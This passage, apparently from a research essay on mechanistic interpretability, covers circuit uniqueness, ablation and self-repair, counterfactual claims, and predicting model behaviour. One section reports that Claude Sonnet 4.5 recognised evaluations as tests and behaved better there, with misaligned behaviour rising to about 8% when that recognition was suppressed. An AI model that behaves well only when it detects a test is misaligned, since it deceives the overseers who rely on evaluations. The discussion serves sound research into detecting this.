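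The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second and third need qualification. The rivals in the exclusive-or network each passed one kind of test, and nobody has shown that they would pass all the tests together. Méloux and colleagues judged circuits by their accuracy when run alone. They didn't apply the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which removes the same components from the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still behave alike. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard would require researchers to justify everything a circuit leaves out.

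The third premise depends on what an explanation claims. If a network contains two sets of neurons that can each do a task alone, "this set is sufficient" is true of both. Many of the 85 circuits may be related this way. They conflict only if someone claims that the model uses one set and not the other. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about activation patching, which can show that changing some components is enough to change the output, but not that the model has no other way to produce it.

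Even with these qualifications, the argument implies that researchers who have found one circuit or trained one dictionary can say that it fits, but can't yet call it *the* mechanism or *the* list of features, as they often do.

### Simplicity, breadth and other virtues

One reply is to require more of an explanation than passing a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and give three of them the most weight when choosing between explanations.

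- *Simplicity* can mean naming few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short computer program.
- *Fruitfulness* is the probability that the explanation gives to data its makers didn't have.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit improves the balance between its fit and its complexity, log(accuracy) − complexity.

As an example of the last of these, suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −10 bits and a complexity of 50 bits, so its balance is −60. An exception that covers a failed prediction adds 8 bits of complexity. If log accuracy rises only to −7, the balance falls to −65 and the exception isn't worth adding. If log accuracy rises to −1, the balance improves to −59, which means the original explanation wasn't hard to vary.

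Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, which means connecting many different observations. They rate existing work on circuits poorly for this because it usually treats each task separately. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, since researchers can add more features without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. So far nobody knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

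Some of these virtues cannot settle a conflict between explanations. The two exclusive-or algorithms are equally simple if simplicity means the number of steps, because each has two intermediate steps and a final one. If each NOT also counts, "at least one, and not both" is simpler, because it needs one NOT and the other algorithm needs two. It is hard to see why the network's computation should depend on how one counts. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that researchers should reject an explanation merely because it has one more node than another. In sparse autoencoders, the measure of simplicity can make a practical difference. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, judging dictionaries by the length of the description instead of the number of active features avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives a unique answer. But that answer is unique only relative to the chosen measure.

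An explanation that is hard to vary isn't necessarily the only one either. The definition compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations can each be the best of those similar to it.

Breadth and fruitfulness are more promising criteria because applying them requires new evidence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped to predict the year in a journal citation, which would be a strange coincidence if researchers had misread its role in ordinary sums. Rival explanations that make the same predictions on one set of prompts may make different predictions on another, and researchers can look for prompts where they differ.

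### Settling for an equivalence class

Joshi and colleagues suggest the less demanding goal of stating how far the evidence narrows the possible explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable. If interpretability researchers had several explanations that gave the same answer to every what-if question, they would have little reason to choose between them.

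The explanations in a class may also give the same answers to some questions but not others, so Joshi and colleagues propose matching the class to the task. A researcher who wants to separate two kinds of input with a linear classifier needs to know the representation only up to rotation, stretching and shifting. Steering a model may require only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, but editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual features. The steadier subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found might therefore be enough for steering even where the features are too unstable for editing.

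New kinds of experiment can narrow the class of explanations that fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, researchers can't separate a model's representation of sentiment from its representation of topic using texts in which the two always change together. Some of the same researchers have designed a sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in certain concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts up to their order and scale. The proof is useful because it states the condition to check, though checking it for every concept in a language model would be a large task.

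This seems the right way to report results such as the two formulas for exclusive-or that differ only in notation. It doesn't reconcile the two algorithms in the table, which predict different outcomes for a swap. Putting them in one class would mean admitting that there isn't enough evidence to answer that internal question.

### Judging by usefulness

A more radical reply rejects the first premise. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a real goal. On this view, whether an explanation helps with such tasks matters more than whether it is the only one.

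The team gives several reasons for the change. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off, and dictionaries left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers ablate one component of a network, others compensate, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small, so the results of interventions are hard to interpret. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, and felt in hindsight that this had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful, while tests on practical tasks had taught it more.

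Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Researchers compared the activations from a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They knew little about the mechanism, and features from sparse autoencoders had worked no better.

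Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy doesn't show when that success will carry over to the real goal, unless it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that become unreliable on unfamiliar data. This may not matter for exploration, but people need to know when a method will stop working before they rely on it for safety.

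In the Sonnet example, subtracting the direction may have made the model treat the test as real, but it may also have weakened the model's good behaviour in general. Either effect could explain the rise to 8%, but the 8% is a fair estimate of how the model behaves outside tests only if the first effect alone caused the rise. Google DeepMind names ruling out side effects as a core problem for such work. One could check for the second effect by subtracting the same direction in conversations that don't resemble tests and seeing whether the model behaves worse there too.

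The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep testing on different kinds of data, and it accepts predictions about a model's behaviour as proxy tasks. The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since both want tests that a wrong account would fail. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state beforehand which assumptions a result depends on, so that they know which failures to expect. This asks more of researchers, but trying a method on one new dataset after another can't show which untried case will break it.

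## What a counterfactual claim about a model says

A claim about an untried case is a counterfactual, but researchers use the word for several kinds of claim. An input counterfactual changes the prompt, while an internal one changes an activation. Papers also report the average effect of such changes over many prompts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that some researchers reserve the word for prompts whose correct answer differs from the original prompt's. He uses it for any activation that a component wouldn't take on the given prompt without intervention.

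One of these claims can be true while another is false. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in a prompt changes every activation that depends on that word. Replacing one head's output leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so the result may be a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. An average effect can also differ from the effect on individual prompts. If removing a head raises the right answer's score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the score changes on every prompt.

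### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests, where h is the model's representation at some layer and y is its response.

- *Association*: does h help to predict whether the model refuses? In symbols, p(y | h) ≠ p(y). A successful probe shows that one can read refusal off this layer, but not that the layer computes it.
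- *Intervention*: does the rate of refusal change if researchers set h to a chosen value h̃? They compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed. A difference shows that changing h affects refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals).
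- *Counterfactual*: a jailbreak has succeeded on one particular prompt. What change to h would have made the model refuse that prompt?

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues compare the conclusions researchers would like to draw from three common methods with the conclusions the evidence supports.

| Method | Desired conclusion | What the evidence supports |
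|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | Association: a sparse set of directions reconstructs the training activations well |
| Automated labels | The feature corresponds to the concept in its description | Association: the description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Intervention: ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

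They place all three conclusions on the counterfactual rung. The conclusion about autoencoders fits awkwardly there, because whether a dictionary is unique is a question of identifiability and needn't involve any particular prompt.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Language models classified the claims, with some human checking, and the results depended heavily on how the models read verbs such as "encodes". A researcher who writes "encodes" may mean only that a probe works, so the study is better evidence of loose wording than of mistaken beliefs.

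### Running the model again

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about a single prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". The equivalent claim in medicine is hard to verify. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, a trial can estimate how much the drug raises the recovery rate, but nobody can go back and withhold it from this patient. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps: inferring the unobserved facts about this patient from what happened (*abduction*), changing the treatment (*action*), and working out the result with those facts unchanged (*prediction*).

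*Representation in large language models* (2025) says that with a language model "we do effectively have a time machine". A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see what the model outputs.

Joshi and colleagues' own example shows how strong this objection is. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs only the action step, because it lacks a structural model of how the variables interact. But the network's code is a complete structural model. In their notation, each layer's activations depend only on those of the layer before, so replacing all of layer 5 makes the model give the same answer it gives to the Colosseum prompt.

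Abduction matters when the model chooses its words at random. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.6 and an edit would raise this to 0.9. The program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and refuses if u is below the probability. On this occasion the model complied, so u was above 0.6. With the edit, it would have refused if u was between 0.6 and 0.9, which is three-quarters of the remaining range. The counterfactual probability of refusal is therefore 75%, while the interventional probability, which assumes a fresh draw, is 90%. A researcher who saved u, however, can rerun the edited model with it and get a definite yes or no.

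Interpretability researchers can observe a model's output on one prompt after an edit, whereas medical researchers can't observe what would have happened to one patient under a different treatment. Both have to estimate average effects, which for a model means the average over all the prompts it might receive.

Joshi and colleagues reply, with good reason, that the rerun doesn't show what the edited vector means. Suppose a researcher subtracts a direction labelled "honesty" and the answer changes. The rerun confirms that subtracting this vector changes this answer. But if the honest texts used to find the direction were also more formal, the direction may represent both properties, and the rerun can't show which one changed the answer. The claim that a less honest model would have answered differently remains unverified. To test it, researchers would need texts that vary in honesty but not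 in formality, which is the kind of controlled supervision that Joshi and colleagues ask for. A rerun on one prompt also doesn't show what the same edit would do on another.

Researchers can verify counterfactual claims about specific activations on a specific prompt, so the remaining dispute is about claims stated in terms of concepts. Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual has to specify what stays fixed. For example, "Without this head, the model would have failed" may be true if researchers freeze the later layers at their original values but false if they let those layers change. Researchers can test the claim under either condition.

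### What single ablations miss

Two tiny networks show why this matters. In the first, the input is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is the larger of their two values. In the second, A and B also copy the input, but the output is computed from the input by a route that doesn't use them.

| Change | Output is the larger of A and B | Output bypasses A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None (input 1) | 1 | 1 |
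| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 1 |
| Change the input to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one unit at a time or changing the input gives the same results in both networks. "Removing A would not change the output" is therefore true of both, but "A plays no part in producing the output" is true only of the network that bypasses A. In the other network, removing A and B together has an effect of 1, although the effects of removing each separately add up to 0.

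Neuroscientists have used the same comparison. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to prepare movements. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern did not recover before the delay period ended, which suggested that each hemisphere can restore the other's activity.

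An OR gate outputs the larger of two values that are each 0 or 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections in language-model circuits into types of gate and compares the effects of removing one connection and removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For gates that add up their inputs, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

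Philosophers call the case of A and B overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. He recommends activating components as well as removing them. With input 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1 in the network that uses A and leaves it at 0 in the other. Activating a component can also fail to reveal its effect. If the output were the smaller of A and B, setting A to 1 on input 0 would not change the output, because B would still be 0, but removing A on input 1 would.

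Now suppose that B copies the input only when A is inactive. On input 1, A is 1 and B is 0. Removing A, B or both still gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0, respectively, but now A alone produces the original output and B is a backup. This is called preemption. Researchers can detect it by removing A while holding B at its original value. The output then falls to 0, whereas in the original network it stays at 1. In the network with a backup, the answer to "Would the output have been 1 without A?" is therefore yes if B can respond and no if it can't.

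### Self-repair in language models

GPT-2 small has backups of this sort for its name movers, the heads that raise the score of the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared the effect of removing heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the intact model, the gap between the two names' scores was 2.57. Removing the name movers and their backups, eleven heads in all, reduced the gap by 1.30, but their separate effects added up to only 0.67. Removing the name movers without the backups reduced it by about 0.28. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect.

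In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused this kind of compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on general text. They compare the change in the correct next token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself contributes to that score:

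self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Despite the name, some self-repair involves no backup. Before computing the scores, the model rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then, with no other response from later components,

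change in score = (r − 1) × old score + r × change in direct effect

If the old score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

Self-repair can also come from later neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If the head adds 1 to a score and a neuron responding to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head eliminates both effects, and the score falls by 0.3. This drop fairly measures the head's net contribution, but the same drop would understate the importance of a head with a backup. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role.

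Such cancelling seems to be common even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, though they warn that such extreme edits put the model in states it doesn't normally reach.

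The response also depends on the direction of the edit. Of the directions that dominated a layer's output, the next layer tended to cancel some entirely and strengthen others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often needs extreme strengths, but they haven't tested the idea.

Even with a reliable average, we couldn't predict what removing a head would do on a given prompt. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

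They still think researchers can find circuits by ablation, because self-repair is usually partial and the most important heads stand out by a wide margin. Mueller similarly conceded in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up. But he objects to treating the missed components as a small loss. If models encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, single ablations will keep missing the same kinds.

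Testing every combination would avoid this, but 20 components have about a million combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every combination for small groups of neurons in pre-trained models. It also reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons, so the results of an exhaustive search still depend on the choice of replacement.

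Ablations can also miss causes earlier in a causal chain. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived had there been no boulder. Likewise, one component can affect a second, which affects the output, even though ablating the first leaves the output unchanged.

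Mueller found that an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, was missing causes. The circuit included a feature for the next item in a sequence but nothing leading into it, because the search had kept only components that affected the final answer. When he searched for whatever affected that feature, he found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. He therefore advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about the two components it joins, not about what would happen to the output.

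## Predicting new behaviour from a known mechanism

A circuit describes what a model does on the prompts researchers used to find it, but people will give the model other prompts. Joshi and colleagues borrow a term from causal inference, transportability, for the question of when a conclusion reached in one setting holds in another. A conclusion about a circuit can hold on a new prompt only if the model still uses that circuit there, which researchers can check.

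### Looking for the mechanism on a new prompt

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues used this idea to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, would answer correctly. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism, then changed the prompts in ways that made the model less accurate but left the task the same.

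| Task | Changes to the prompt, with the model's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|
| Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Chinese names (98% to 83%); new wording (98% to 71%) |
| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| Name the country a city is in | Prompt in Japanese (90% to 86%); examples from a single country (90% to 78%) |
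| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% to 60%); an extra option falsely stating that A is correct (65% to 55%) |
| Hide all knowledge of Harry Potter when asked which book a passage is from | Longer passages (97% to 96%); new wording (97% to 92%) |

Huang and colleagues' main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions on new prompts. In the names task, the algorithm works out whether the name to give came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. The position is the algorithm's intermediate variable. They first find the part of the residual stream that holds this variable, using 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. They then apply interchange interventions to that part when they test a new prompt.

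1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of the activation that holds the position. Suppose the position should be "first".
2. Take a verified prompt, one that the model is known to answer correctly, in which Mary comes first and John second.
3. Run the model on the verified prompt with the saved position in place of its own. If the new prompt produced a normal "first", the model should now answer "Mary", whatever it answered before.
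4. Repeat this with many verified prompts. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected name.

The swap in step 3 changes only the position and keeps everything else about the verified prompt:

patched activation = base − P(base) + P(source)

Here the base is the activation on the verified prompt, the source is the activation on the new one, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the position's subspace. If 18 of 20 swaps work, the score is 0.9 and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. If only 9 work, the model may not have computed the position in the usual way, and its answer is less likely to be right.

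Their other method, *value probing*, avoids the repeated runs. Researchers train a classifier on the verified prompts to read the variable's value from the same subspace, and use the probability it assigns to the most likely value as the score. A probability of 0.98 for "first" on a new prompt means the position is clear, while 0.55 means the activation lies close to the boundary between the two values, which suggests the model's answer may be wrong. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

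### How well the predictions held up

Huang and colleagues compared the methods by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One rival method used the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Another used a probe trained on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

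On ordinary prompts, the older methods did nearly as well as counterfactual simulation and sometimes better. On the changed prompts, counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84% above earlier baselines. When the names were Chinese, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. One version of the cities task began each prompt with two example cities from the same country. When the examples came from Suriname instead of Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72% and the best confidence score fell from about 0.93 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

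Value probing was much less reliable. It scored higher than the model's confidence when the currency changed (0.777 against 0.631) but lower with Chinese names (0.611 against 0.767). Results also depend on where researchers apply a method, and the better location varied with the change to the prompt. With Chinese names, a probe for correctness scored 0.806 on the subspace that holds the position and 0.541 on activations outside it. When the researchers reworded the prompt instead, the probe scored higher outside the subspace (0.749 against 0.665).

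The near-perfect result on names needs careful interpretation. To know which name a swap should produce, researchers need the position that the new prompt should have given. Huang and colleagues allow this to come from either the prompt or the model's answer. Taking it from the prompt requires already knowing the right answer, which is easy in a puzzle about repeated names but impossible for a question that nobody has answered.

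Counterfactual simulation gained little over confidence on the multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.785 against 0.810 on the ordinary version, and 0.810 against 0.770 when there was a misleading extra option. Huang and colleagues note that these questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only their format. The known mechanism covers how the model turns its choice of option into a letter. If the model gets the algebra wrong, chooses option B and reports "B" in the usual way, the swaps will work as well as they would for a right answer.

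The results also offer a way to choose between competing accounts of where a model stores a variable. Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better predictions, except when the accuracy was close to 100%. Swapping some early-layer representations almost always had the expected effect, yet those representations predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. If swaps work equally well at two locations, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

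Counterfactual simulation works only if someone has already found the model's algorithm, and the one proposed for prices was slightly wrong. It checks both bounds, but the model seems to answer "no" as soon as the price fails the lower one. The method for locating variables also assumes that each one occupies a linear subspace. Above all, counterfactual simulation predicts only whether an answer is right, and it needs the model's activations on the new prompt. It could warn a user not to trust an answer, but a person who has only the explanation can't use it to forecast what the model will do.

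### From numerals to words

A much simpler check requires no algorithm. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models additions and subtractions written in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the 1% of feed-forward neurons that most affected the model's answer.

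The circuits for English shared the most neurons with those for numerals, about a quarter on average. Spanish came next and then Italian, the same order as their accuracy. Models with more overlap between English and numerals also did better in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. All of these figures are imprecise because there were only 13 models.

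They could also make predictions about single problems by measuring how much the numeral circuit contributed to the model's answer. When the circuit contributed little, the model almost always got the problem wrong. When it contributed a lot, the model did better but still often failed. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient, since the model also has to read "forty-four" correctly and write out its answer in words.

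In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the model's uncertainty about its next word predicted success about as well as the circuit did in English, and better in the other languages. In Spanish, it accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness, compared with 5.3% for the circuit. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what algorithm the shared neurons carry out, or when the relationship should break down. Their result is a useful correlation between a circuit and success, but it doesn't explain how the models add.

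### Circuits on reworded prompts

These methods take a circuit found on one kind of prompt and look for signs of it on another. Researchers can also test the circuit itself on the second kind of prompt by ablating the rest of the network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* for 32 variants of four tasks in three models. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested whether it reproduced the model's behaviour on a related variant as well as that variant's own circuit did.

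Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The researchers counted any shortfall larger than the random variation in their measurements as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. One task gave the contents of several boxes and asked what was in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

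Collecting more varied prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of arithmetic and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. Yet the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, worse than ablating everything. The combined circuit seems to have contained two separate mechanisms. A researcher who mistook it for one mechanism would have little basis for predicting the model's behaviour on a third kind of question.

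Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are more pessimistic. They ran a separate circuit search on each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentences came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so noise in the search can't explain the difference. Since nobody can list every way of wording a task, they argue that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers the whole task, or to predict reliably how steering a circuit will work on new wordings.

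Circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but they worked on each other's prompts. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that had learned separate rules for two kinds of prompt.

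Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the structure of the prompt, so their result doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, but it does mean that low overlap alone can't show that a model uses a different mechanism. The transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found are better evidence of that, and they suggest that a circuit's success on one format doesn't reliably predict its success on another. When testing a circuit, researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that their search didn't select. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

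### Proofs that cover every input

Any test on new prompts leaves other prompts untested, but a proof could cover them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how to build such a proof from an account of a network's mechanism. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test every one, which would be infeasible for a language model. The full test takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average.

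The network's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. On the input (10, 25, 50, 49), the number 50 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets most of the rest.

Because the networks have so few parts, Gross and colleagues could prove that correct answers on some inputs guarantee correct answers on others. Suppose a network is right on every sequence that contains 50, ends in 49 and uses no other number except 10. Suppose it is also right on every such sequence with 25 in place of 10. Then it must also be right on (10, 25, 50, 49). They therefore only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and they reduced the work further by assuming the least favourable order of the numbers. The resulting proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times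 fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees at least 95% accuracy on average.

Shorter proofs rely more heavily on the explanation. Because the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest, these proofs don't check each such number separately. An ordinary ablation might replace the contribution of these numbers with an average, but a proof has to assume the most harmful contribution they could make. The best of these proofs took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed only 70% accuracy. Some of the others also treat the head's preference for large numbers as a single direction, and their guarantees were tighter for networks where this was more nearly true. A guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one mathematical trick for bounding sums, the 70% guarantee fell to 35%.

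The main obstacle is that small errors compound. If each of four steps could be 10% too high, the result could be 46% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). In practice such errors often cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without showing why they must. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers later extended the method to modular addition and related operations, and again found that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. They wrote those proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to applying the method to larger models. The paper explores deriving a proof from a crosscoder, a type of feature dictionary that can cover several layers.

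Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a more limited guarantee. They take an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most, and certify that it holds for every change to that input within a set bound. This guarantee is stronger than a single observation, but it covers the attention pattern, not the model's answer, and a reworded prompt could easily fall outside the bound.

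### Errors foreseen from a circuit

A proof gives a minimum accuracy, but a good explanation should also let us predict which mistakes a model will make. The clearest example comes from the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. One of these models predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit for this task has just seven nodes and four connections. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

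Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model classifies both correctly. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as flat. A stray opening bracket earlier in the text should cause the opposite error, by raising a flat list's average at ten tokens to 0.2.

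Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model failed to close nested ones correctly, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. Anyone who has read the description of the circuit can predict which lists the model will get wrong and what mistake it will make, without looking at its activations. The result for dense models is more surprising and harder to interpret, since they could make the same mistake for a different reason.

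Few circuits in ordinary language models are this easy to use. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama3-8B does short sums such as 226 − 68. It reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, in which many neurons each follow a rule of thumb. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If other neurons raise the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules, and further rules can decide between them. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such rules, and concluded that the rules together account for most of the model's accuracy.

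This "bag of heuristics" is a reason to expect mistakes wherever too few rules support the right answer. A model that carried digits as people learn to at school would not make mistakes for this reason. But predicting which sums the model will get wrong would require adding up the contributions of thousands of neurons for each sum, which would take longer than running the model.

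## Whether an explanation lets its reader predict the model

Gao and colleagues predicted a model's mistakes on nested lists using a circuit they had found themselves. An explanation should also work for someone who had no part in finding it. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's outputs when given the explanation. The reader can be a person, but most recent studies use another language model, which is cheaper.

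The usual test goes as follows.

1. Show the reader a question and the model's answer to it.
2. Show a changed version of the question and ask what the model will answer.
3. Add an explanation of the original answer and ask again.
4. Run the model on the changed question and mark both predictions.

The explanation's value is the accuracy the reader gains between steps 2 and 3. An invented example shows why step 2 matters. A model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income was too low. Readers given this explanation predict the model's decisions on 100 slightly different applications and get 80 right. But small changes often leave a decision the same, so readers who simply assumed another rejection each time might have got 78 right. The explanation would then have gained them only 2 points. If they would have got 60 right without it, it gained them 20.

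A reader who starts at 78% also has less room to improve than one who starts at 60%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan model this is 0.02 ÷ 0.22, or 9%, in one case and 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 50%, in the other. An explanation that makes every prediction right scores 100%, and one that causes more errors than it corrects has a negative score. The 50% could mean that the explanation corrected 20 predictions and caused no new errors, or corrected 30 and caused 10.

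### What readers like and what helps them

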